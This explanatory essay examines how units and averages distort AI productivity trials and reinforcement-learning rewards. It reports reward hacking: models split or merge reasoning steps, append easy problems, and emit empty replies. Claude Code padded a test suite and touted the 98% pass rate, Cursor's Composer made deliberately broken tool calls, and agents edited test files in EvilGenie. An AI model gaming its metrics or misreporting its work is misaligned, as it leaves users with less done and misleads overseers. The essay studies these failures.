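METR designed a trial to avoid the problem of changing units. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real bugs, features and other issues that they planned to work on. The programmers forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. If a programmer later divided an issue into three pull requests, the researchers still counted it as one issue and used the total time spent on it.

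The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. With early-2025 AI tools, they took 19% longer to complete an issue, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster.

The slowdown in the raw averages is larger, at 34%, partly because the AI group got harder issues by chance. Becker and colleagues corrected for this mix effect using the forecasts that programmers made before the coin toss.

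The list of issues was fixed, but the amount of work in each one could still vary. Programmers with AI might have added features or documentation they would otherwise have left out. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of their issues, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. The programmers who said AI had led them to expand their work were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against extra work as the cause of the slowdown.

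METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. The confidence intervals for both the returning and the new programmers include zero effect.

| | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | METR's second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022–23 | February–June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Programmers analysed | 4,867 at three companies | 16 on open-source projects | 57 on open-source projects |
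| What the experimenters randomised | Access for people or teams | AI use on each issue | AI use on each task |
| Outcome | Pull requests per week | Time per issue | Time per task |
| Result with AI | 26% more | 19% longer | 18% shorter (returning programmers), 4% shorter (new ones) |
| 95% interval | 6% to 46% more | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer (returning), 15% shorter to 9% longer (new) |

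### Why the trials disagree

Becker and colleagues point out that an AI tool can raise the number of pull requests without raising productivity. But programmers would have to split their work into much smaller requests to explain the whole gap between this result and that of Cui and colleagues. Programmers who take 19% longer over each piece of work complete 16% less in the same number of hours. If they also submitted 26% more pull requests, each request would contain about a third less work. At Microsoft, commits per pull request fell by only 7%.

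Other trials with fixed tasks also weaken the case for attributing the results to units. Becker and colleagues list three earlier studies that set the task in advance, and all three found gains from AI, of 21%, 56% and 65%. Those studies used artificial tasks, such as writing a simple web server from scratch, which may suit AI better than changes to a large, old program.

The trials also differed in their participants and tools. The METR programmers knew their projects very well, and they reported that AI was most useful on unfamiliar work. Cui and colleagues found a similar tendency at Microsoft, where pull requests rose by 39% among developers with less time at the company and by 13% among those with more, though this difference may be due to chance. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that could edit several files. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could differ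 considerably from the estimates. Pull request counts may overstate the benefits of AI, but these trials cannot show by how much.

### The tasks that programmers leave out

Defining tasks before randomisation prevents programmers from changing the unit afterwards, but they can still choose which tasks to submit. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

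Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Doing all ten takes 20 hours with AI and 56 hours without, a saving of 64%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, a perfectly run trial will find that AI saves no time. This is dropping, but the programmer does it to avoid tedious work, and it makes the AI tool's score worse.

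METR's trial also lost programmers who were unwilling to work without AI, a problem that probably got worse when METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR concludes that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. Time was also hard to measure, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

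The first trial also involved some selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The trial also asked programmers to break up issues that would take more than two hours. Doing this before the coin toss did not favour either group, but it meant the result applied mainly to small, well-defined pieces of work. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the issues where programmers had predicted the largest benefits from AI, so including the missing tasks might well have made the overall result more favourable to AI.

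*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, tried to estimate how much selection could matter. It raised the overall estimated speedup from about 6% to about 20% by giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and programmers that seemed to benefit most from AI. It used values that favoured a high figure, so 20% is an illustration rather than a best guess. Reweighting also cannot recover the effect on withheld tasks if they were unlike any that programmers submitted.

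METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop programmers from choosing them, but the tasks would no longer be part of their ordinary work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so each programmer used AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason to decline to take part. The trial would also be less able to detect an effect.

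## Training experiments with averages over steps and tokens

Programmers in METR's trials could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A language model in training can't skip problems, but it can vary how many steps and tokens it uses to answer them. If its score is an average over those steps or tokens, varying them changes the denominator.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program or another model gives each solution a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The reward can depend only on the final answer, or come from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

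### Rewarding the share of correct steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared several ways of turning step scores into a reward. They taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, to put each solution step between tags, then trained it on 17,000 problems with 16 attempts at each. A process reward model marked each step as correct or incorrect and judged the whole solution, without access to the correct answers.

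One of the rewards was

$$0.4\cdot\frac{k}{n}+0.6\cdot y,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps marked correct, $n$ is the number of steps, and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a solution has five steps, one of them wrong, and the reward model rejects it. The share of correct steps is 4/5, or 0.80. Splitting each correct step into three raises the share to 12/13, or 0.92, and the reward from 0.32 to 0.37, even though the error is still there. However finely the steps are split, a rejected solution can't score above 0.40, which is less than the 0.60 minimum for an accepted one.

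The model learned to split its steps, and the average number of steps and the average reward both rose throughout training. One problem was to find the number bases above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. The model's solution had 19 steps at round 80 of training and 39 at round 270. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the earlier one converted the two numbers into ordinary notation in two steps and the later one in nine.

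If the reward model marked every step correct, both solutions would have a share of 100%, so splitting raises the share only when some steps are marked wrong. The longer solution wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then rules it out two steps later. One wrong step out of 39 leaves a share of 97.4%, compared with 94.7% for one out of 19.

That difference changes the reward by only about 0.01, but the training algorithm can magnify it. For each problem, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 solutions and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the reward model accepts all 16, and half of them earn 0.98 and half 0.99. The adjusted scores are then −1 and +1, the same as if half the solutions had earned 0 and half had earned 1. The number of steps can therefore strongly influence what the model learns from problems it already solves reliably.

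Rahman and colleagues measured average accuracy on the competition mathematics tests MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Training with random rewards left accuracy at 29.67%.

| Reward | Accuracy | Effect on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole solution | 41.13% | None reported |
| Share of correct steps (40%) and verdict (60%) | Lowest of the four designs that use the reward model (charted without a figure) | Splitting |
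| Verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0% | Splitting, unless a penalty discourages it |
| Verdict (80%) and step marks divided by the number of steps (20%) | 41.19% | Merging into one step, unless a penalty discourages it |
| Match with the known answer | 38% | None reported |

The reward that averaged over steps did worst, and Rahman and colleagues blame the splitting. Another possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per solution, since unnecessary steps could use up tokens the model needed to finish. The ranking of the other designs is less certain. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds about 1.1 points to the three-test average, and the best design's lead of 3 points amounts to fewer than three problems. Rahman and colleagues also don't say whether the runs that scored 44.0% and 41.19% included penalties to control the number of steps.

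The design that scored 44.0% credits or blames a step only if the step's mark agrees with the verdict on the whole solution, so a correct step in a rejected solution isn't penalized. A rejected solution gets no penalty if none of its steps is marked wrong. Without a penalty on steps, solutions kept growing, and the reward model found few errors in the long ones.

A cruder exploit did far more damage, reducing accuracy almost to zero. When Rahman and colleagues removed their formatting rules and based the reward only on the verdict, the model attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk that takes 204 minutes, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward. The reward model graded the appended problem, so this padding replaced the hard unit with an easy one. Requiring exactly one answer,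 with nothing after it, prevented the exploit.

### Putting the whole solution in one step

The fourth reward in the table instead led the model to write fewer steps. It gave each correct step $+1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to put its entire solution between one pair of tags. The reward model still tried to parse this as several steps, but it typically marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive score.

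Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1, while each of ten correct steps earns only 0.1. This dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the ten steps still add up to 1. Before adding up the rewards, the algorithm also subtracts from each one the average reward over all steps in all 16 solutions. If that average is 0.1, a correct solution in ten steps totals 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, while the same solution in one step totals 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The average acts as a deduction per step, much as $\lambda$ does in Dinkelbach's method, and it is subtracted fewer times from a solution with fewer steps.

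Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, got the same result from a similar formula. From a solution's total reward, they subtracted the average step reward in the other solutions to the same problem, once for each step. Suppose a two-step solution and a five-step solution both have a total reward of 0.6, and the average is 0.1. The two-step solution ends up with 0.4 and the five-step one with 0.1. The model eventually wrote a single very long step, so its reasoning could no longer be checked step by step.

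They solved this by changing the denominator used to calculate the amount to subtract. Their final method, PURE, divides by the maximum number of tokens allowed in a solution. This maximum is the same for every solution, so the model can't reduce the subtraction by merging steps.

### Adding up the step rewards

A reward that sums step scores has no denominator to manipulate, but every extra step with a positive score increases the reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed how serious this problem can be by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus a score of up to 1 for each step.

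When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model produced steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics. The process reward model gave "Solve" a score of 0.93, so six steps like that score higher in total than a correct answer. Later steps contained a single word or an emoji, and even "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The solution's total was 146.42, which required at least about 140 steps.

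Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.93 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.20 gets −0.70. An extra step therefore adds at most zero, so the model can improve its step rewards only by removing bad steps.

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. If a solution has $K$ steps with scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer, the one before it gets its full score, and the rest cancel:

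$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1.$$

The rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. The payments in Zanolini and Le's contests cancel in the same way, so splitting an improvement there earns nothing. Each step before the last still gets credit for its own quality, because the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $r_k$.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
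|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.16% after one pass through the data |
| Correct answers and standardised step scores | 29.66% after two passes, 12.36% after five |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.44% |

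Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but training with both beat training with only a reward for correct answers by less than 1 percentage point. Gao and colleagues found gains on nearly every measure for six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so the benefit appears to be real but small.

They also tried two older remedies on solutions they had padded with copies of the last sentence. One subtracts a constant for each step, and the other normalises the rewards by length. With enough copies, both gave the padded solution a higher score than the original.

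Summed rewards also failed in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but in a different way. Their reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and lower scores to calculations, which are easier to get wrong. The model being trained learned to write the discussion and leave out the calculations. Training collapsed at round 25, and by round 80 average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

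### Taking the minimum

PURE scores a solution by its worst step. Developers often do this when they use a process reward model to choose the best of many finished solutions, and Cheng and colleagues reasoned that training should follow the same rule. If step $w$ is the worst, its score becomes the return, the total training uses to assign credit, for that step and every step before it. Steps after $w$ get zero because they can't change the minimum.

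The table compares the three rules, using the earlier solution with four correct steps, worth 1 each, and one wrong step, worth 0.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five steps | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Each correct step cut in three | 12 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Wrong step left out | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything in one step, error detected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything in one step, error missed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

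Splitting correct steps increases the sum and the average but leaves the minimum unchanged. A reward for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, responds to splitting the same way as the average in this table. However, an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model can protect its score by leaving out anything risky.

PURE also uses an approximation to the minimum, which is easier to add to existing training programs. It multiplies each step's score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for low scores, and adds up the results:

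$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{e^{-r_1/T}+\dots+e^{-r_n/T}}\,r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, this sum approaches the minimum. Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1, which brings the sum close to the minimum when one step scores much lower than the others. When the scores are similar, splitting the better steps still raises the sum. For four steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.7, the sum is 0.77. Cutting each of the better steps into three raises it to 0.82, although the minimum is still 0.7. Cheng and colleagues don't report that their models exploited this.

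With this reward, training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests for the best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores only | 49.3% |
| Minimum of step scores, with known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Most of the last row's lead comes from one test, AMC 2023, on which the version trained with the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four tests, the three trained versions averaged within 0.7 points of one another. So taking the minimum made step scores usable in training, but there is little sign that the model learned more from them than from correct answers. The versions trained with step scores did learn faster, needing only about 30% as many rounds to reach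 the same accuracy on one of the tests.

At about round 270, the version trained only on step scores began to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step without seeing what comes next, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. This is an extreme case of the incentive to leave things out. Mixing in problems with known answers prevented these replies.

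Even when answers can be checked against known ones, training can fail if step scores are given too much weight. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at round 365. Four rounds earlier, the model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so the answer checker marked them correct. Withholding rewards for repetitive solutions did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

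### Dividing by the number of tokens

Averaging over tokens can affect training even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a positive or negative score depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average, and every token in the answer receives that score. Standard GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers.

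If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Each token in a long answer therefore gets less correction than each token in a short one if the answer is wrong, and less encouragement if it is right.

Dividing by length is a mistake because of how the probability of a whole answer depends on its tokens. The model chooses tokens one after another, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

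$$\log P(\text{answer})=\log P(\text{token }1)+\dots+\log P(\text{token }n).$$

To make an answer less likely in proportion to its penalty, the algorithm should add up the adjustments for all the answer's tokens. GRPO divides that total by the number of tokens, $n$, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a thousandth of the intended correction, and one of 100 tokens gets a hundredth.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and found the same division in five widely used open-source training programs for an older algorithm, PPO, even though the formula for PPO doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Pretraining packs text into blocks of the same length, so dividing by length affects every block equally. In reinforcement learning, the divisor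 is no longer constant because the model determines the length.

Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead. It also no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are almost always answered right or almost always answered wrong. They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues show the lengths only in charts.

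Developers had often treated longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason more carefully. This comparison suggests that the averaging caused part of the increase in length. Answers also became longer under Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, so the averaging bias can't explain all of the increase.

### Flawed rewards and flawed updates

GRPO's length bias resembles step splitting, but it comes from the training algorithm, not the reward. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, but the algorithm corrects long mistakes too weakly. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the reward itself was higher for a solution with more steps. A better training algorithm would fix GRPO's length bias but make step splitting worse, because the model would learn sooner how to split steps for a higher reward.

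The collapse into a single step is more like the length bias. Ten correct steps worth 0.1 each and one correct step worth 1 have the same total reward, and they differ only when the algorithm subtracts an average from every step. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in their derivation that an algorithm can safely subtract a baseline only if the baseline doesn't depend on the token being scored. Subtracting an average once per step violates this condition because a token that starts a new step also adds another subtraction, which in practice adds a per-step penalty that the original reward didn't have.

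This distinction matters for choosing a fix. Formatting rules, Clip, Delta and the minimum all change what the model is rewarded for, while Dr. GRPO keeps the reward for each answer and changes how strongly the model learns from it.

### How much the corrections matter

Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of changing the average. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by length. Training with GSPO steadily shortened the answers of one model that reads both images and text, while training with GRPO lengthened them.

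The same division can make answers longer or shorter because it favours short right answers and long wrong ones. The outcome depends on which kind has more influence on training. Both algorithms ignore some answers or tokens so that no single update changes the model too much. GSPO discards whole answers, and in practice more of them are wrong than right. Right answers therefore have more influence, so training favours shorter answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the two effects generally balance in plain GRPO, so the effect of the length bias there is "not very significant".

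Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. The first row shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, and the second shows average accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Model | Length with GSPO | Length with LUSPO | Accuracy with GSPO | Accuracy with LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
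| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

The differences were much smaller for the model that reads images. Its average accuracy on six tests was 44.0% with GRPO, 43.6% with GSPO and 45.6% with LUSPO. GRPO and GSPO ended up only 0.4 points apart, although GRPO had lengthened the answers and GSPO had shortened them. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew longer under GSPO too, but LUSPO still led by 2.3 points.

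In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO's average with a popular alternative that pools all the tokens from all the answers to a question. GRPO takes an average of ratios, which gives each answer equal weight, while pooling takes a ratio of totals, which gives each token equal weight.

Pooling creates a different bias. Suppose a group has eight right answers of 500 tokens each and eight wrong answers of 1,500 tokens each. The wrong answers contain three-quarters of the tokens, so they get three times as much weight as the right ones. Huang and colleagues propose pooling the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weighting the two results by the number of right and wrong answers. Here the two sets would have equal total weight, but a long wrong answer would still count for more than a short wrong one.

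The experiments trained two models on two sets of problems and measured average accuracy on six mathematics and programming tests. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy during training, then the final accuracy.

| Model and training problems | Average per answer | Pooled tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
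| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Within each row, the methods' peak accuracies during training differ by less than 1.4 points, and no method is best in every row. The gap is larger at the end of training, reaching 3.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Choosing the wrong average would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if a developer keeps the best version of the model from training, but could reduce it more if they keep the last one.

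Huang and colleagues link the differences between the models to answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which hurts a method that gives every answer the same weight. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap in length between right and wrong answers, which hurts pooling.

Removing a length bias doesn't show whether answers should be longer or shorter. Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers without hurting accuracy, while LUSPO produced longer answers and higher accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) offer a possible explanation in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three models using various length-control methods and found that accuracy often peaked at a middle length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best version with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens per answer and got 24.7% of answers right. A version trained with pooled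 tokens and no penalty averaged more than 12,000 tokens and got 19.5% right.

The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version did as well as or slightly better than the best penalised one. Nohara and colleagues found that as answers grew longer, the most common answer to a problem kept becoming more accurate, even when the average answer did not. Someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore benefit from longer reasoning than someone who asks only once.

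## Coding agents at work

In everyday use, a coding agent often creates the units that go into its own score, because it writes the tests, makes the edits and opens the pull requests.

### A compiler that passed 98% of its tests

In 2026 the software engineer James Miles asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, to build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. As Miles recounts in *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, the prompt defined the agent's "reward signal" as the number of passing tests divided by the total number of tests. Miles did not use this number to train the model.

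The prompt also told the agent to write tests and collect existing ones, so the agent controlled the denominator. After about eight hours of work, the compiler passed every test the agent had written and about 80% of those from open-source collections. The agent then began to skip difficult tests. It listed seven that needed missing language features or careful debugging, and added, "Let me add more tests." It later reported that 341 of 348 tests passed, or 98.0%, and called this "an excellent result".

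The seven skipped tests still counted as failures, so the agent was padding the test suite rather than dropping failures from it. Another 352 easy tests would have brought the score to 693 out of 700, or 99%, without fixing any of the seven. Fixing one of the seven would have raised the score from 98.0% to 98.3%, and so would adding 58 passing tests. The agent had described each bug as "a day's work", and 58 simple tests probably take much less than a day to write.

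In the full prompt, published in *An AI Wrote a C Compiler*, Miles told the agent to add tests only when all the existing ones passed, and otherwise to go back to the compiler. The prompt also included "Don't cheat!" The agent therefore departed from the prompt's procedure while improving the score the prompt specified. Miles had considered forbidding changes to existing tests, but the feedback from Google's Gemini model was that early tests would contain mistakes that needed correcting. A ban on editing tests would not have prevented the padding unless it also covered adding new ones.

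New tests can be valuable if they are likely to find faults. Compiling and running the game Doom helped Miles find 37 bugs that the compiler's own tests had missed.

Agents also add many tests when nobody has told them to maximise a pass rate. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that pull requests written with agents more often add tests, while those written by people more often change or delete existing ones. The extra tests often check little that is new. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined requests in which agents had changed both code and tests. The agents' tests increased coverage, the share of changed lines that at least one test runs, in only 35.9% of the Java requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. A large number of new passing tests is therefore weak evidence of either gaming or better testing.

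### The agent's confession

When Miles asked the agent why it was skipping hard tests and adding new ones, it answered that more tests would cover more of the C language standard. Miles then told it to look at its list of skipped tests and at how the numerator and denominator had changed over the last few hours. The agent replied, "I've been gaming the reward signal," and explained that adding easy tests had made failures a smaller share of the total. It promised to add no more tests until it had cleared the list, then fixed the bugs.

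The explanation is right about the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because Miles's second question nearly stated the answer and the agent was quick to criticise itself. Earlier in the project, after the agent put off a problem, Miles wrote only "Explain." The agent replied, "You're right, that was a cop-out," although Miles had not accused it of anything.

Research on other models gives further reason for caution. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would behave with what they did, and found an average correlation of 0.04 when the models were asked directly. The models tended to understate their harmful behaviour, but a confession may not be reliable either, because some models confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed four traits that nobody had trained it to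 have, such as a habit of inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

The agent's messages from before the confession are better evidence. They show that it set aside hard tests, added others and reported the resulting score with approval. An agent that moved on to work it could finish, without considering the ratio, might have done the same. Rerunning the project without the sentence about the reward would help to tell these explanations apart, but Miles does not report trying this.

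### Training Composer on its users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions during live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result before releasing it.

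Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Suppose Composer has a 90% chance of success on each of 60 tasks and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it attempts all 100, it completes about 66. If it makes a broken call on each of the 40 hard tasks, the training data contain only the other 60, of which it completes about 54. Its measured success rate rises from about 66% to 90%, but users get about 12 fewer completed tasks.

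The model learned to make broken calls even though its developers threw those examples away, likely because training made failed attempts less probable. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, so other responses had to become more probable, and broken calls were never penalised. Cursor solved this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, skipping the hard tasks would then score 54%, compared with 66% for attempting them.

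Composer also learned a less obvious way to avoid being scored. Part of its reward depended on its edits to users' code, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward function never reversed this incentive, so the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but do not say how they changed it. Penalising every question would have been a poor fix, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

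The same incentive could affect one of Cursor's metrics. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the company reports a 2.28% improvement in "Agent edit persists in codebase". If this is the share of edits that users keep, a model could improve it by making only safe edits. The test also showed a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages and a 10.3% fall in response time. These are not measured per edit, but a model could improve them too by attempting less.

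Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulation, because users who want to get work done will object. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave a task unfinished. Users are less likely to object to a question that sounds sensible, and no single user can see that Composer is asking more questions and making fewer edits across the service.

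Cursor's next model needed similar corrections. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company penalised habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also added further rewards when new behaviours appeared during training, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor adopted both of Dr. GRPO's corrections as well, so its training algorithm does not divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards.

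### Average complexity per function

Jackson and colleagues also mention, as an example of reward hacking, that a model might split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. They do not say that Composer did this, and they do not name the metric. A common one is cyclomatic complexity, which for a single function is the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, plus one.

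A function with 11 decision points has a complexity of 12. If a programmer or an agent cuts it into six functions and keeps all 11 decisions, the total complexity is 11 + 6 = 17, and the average is 17/6, or about 2.8. In general, $d$ decision points in $n$ functions give

$$\text{total}=d+n,\qquad \text{average}=1+\frac{d}{n}.$$

| Functions | Decision points | Total complexity | Average per function |
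|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 11 | 22 | 2 |

Splitting functions lowers the average complexity per function but raises the total, so an agent scored on the total would have a reason to merge everything into one function. The number of decision points stays the same either way. Programmers often have good reasons to split a long function, since short ones can be easier to read, test and reuse. Average complexity can fall whether the splitting is useful or pointless.

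### What case reports can establish

Miles and Cursor chose to publish these incidents because they were surprising or instructive. Such reports can show that a behaviour occurs, and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it occurs. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many similar projects had no such incidents, and few people write about those.

Collecting more cases does not solve this problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. It leaves out most staged demonstrations and concentrates on behaviour that emerged while researchers were working on something else, so it is useful evidence that such behaviour arises in ordinary research. But the 26 cases can't show how often it arises, because we don't know how many times it could have occurred.

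Researchers can calculate a clear cheating rate if they choose the tasks themselves, because they know the denominator. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, for instance by letting them edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly on some problems. The rate may differ in ordinary work, where cheating may be harder or less useful.

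### Merge rates of pull requests

Researchers often compare coding agents by merge rate, the share of an agent's pull requests that a project accepts into its code. Many use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by agents in public GitHub repositories. It had 456,535 pull requests when *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it, and the paper *AIDev* (2026) reports 932,791.

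*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) calculated merge rates for 33,596 of these requests, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. It divided merged requests by all requests, including those still open. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected 9,428 agent requests from Python projects and counted only closed ones, meaning those merged or rejected. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a tracker covering public GitHub projects, also divides by closed requests, but it publishes the number opened as well, so readers can calculate both rates. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, another tracker, uses its own methods to identify agents' work.

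| Agent | AIDev, merged of all | Python projects, merged of closed | Logicstar, merged of closed | Logicstar, merged of all | Amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% | 83.7% | 55.0% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% | 74.1% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 80.5% |

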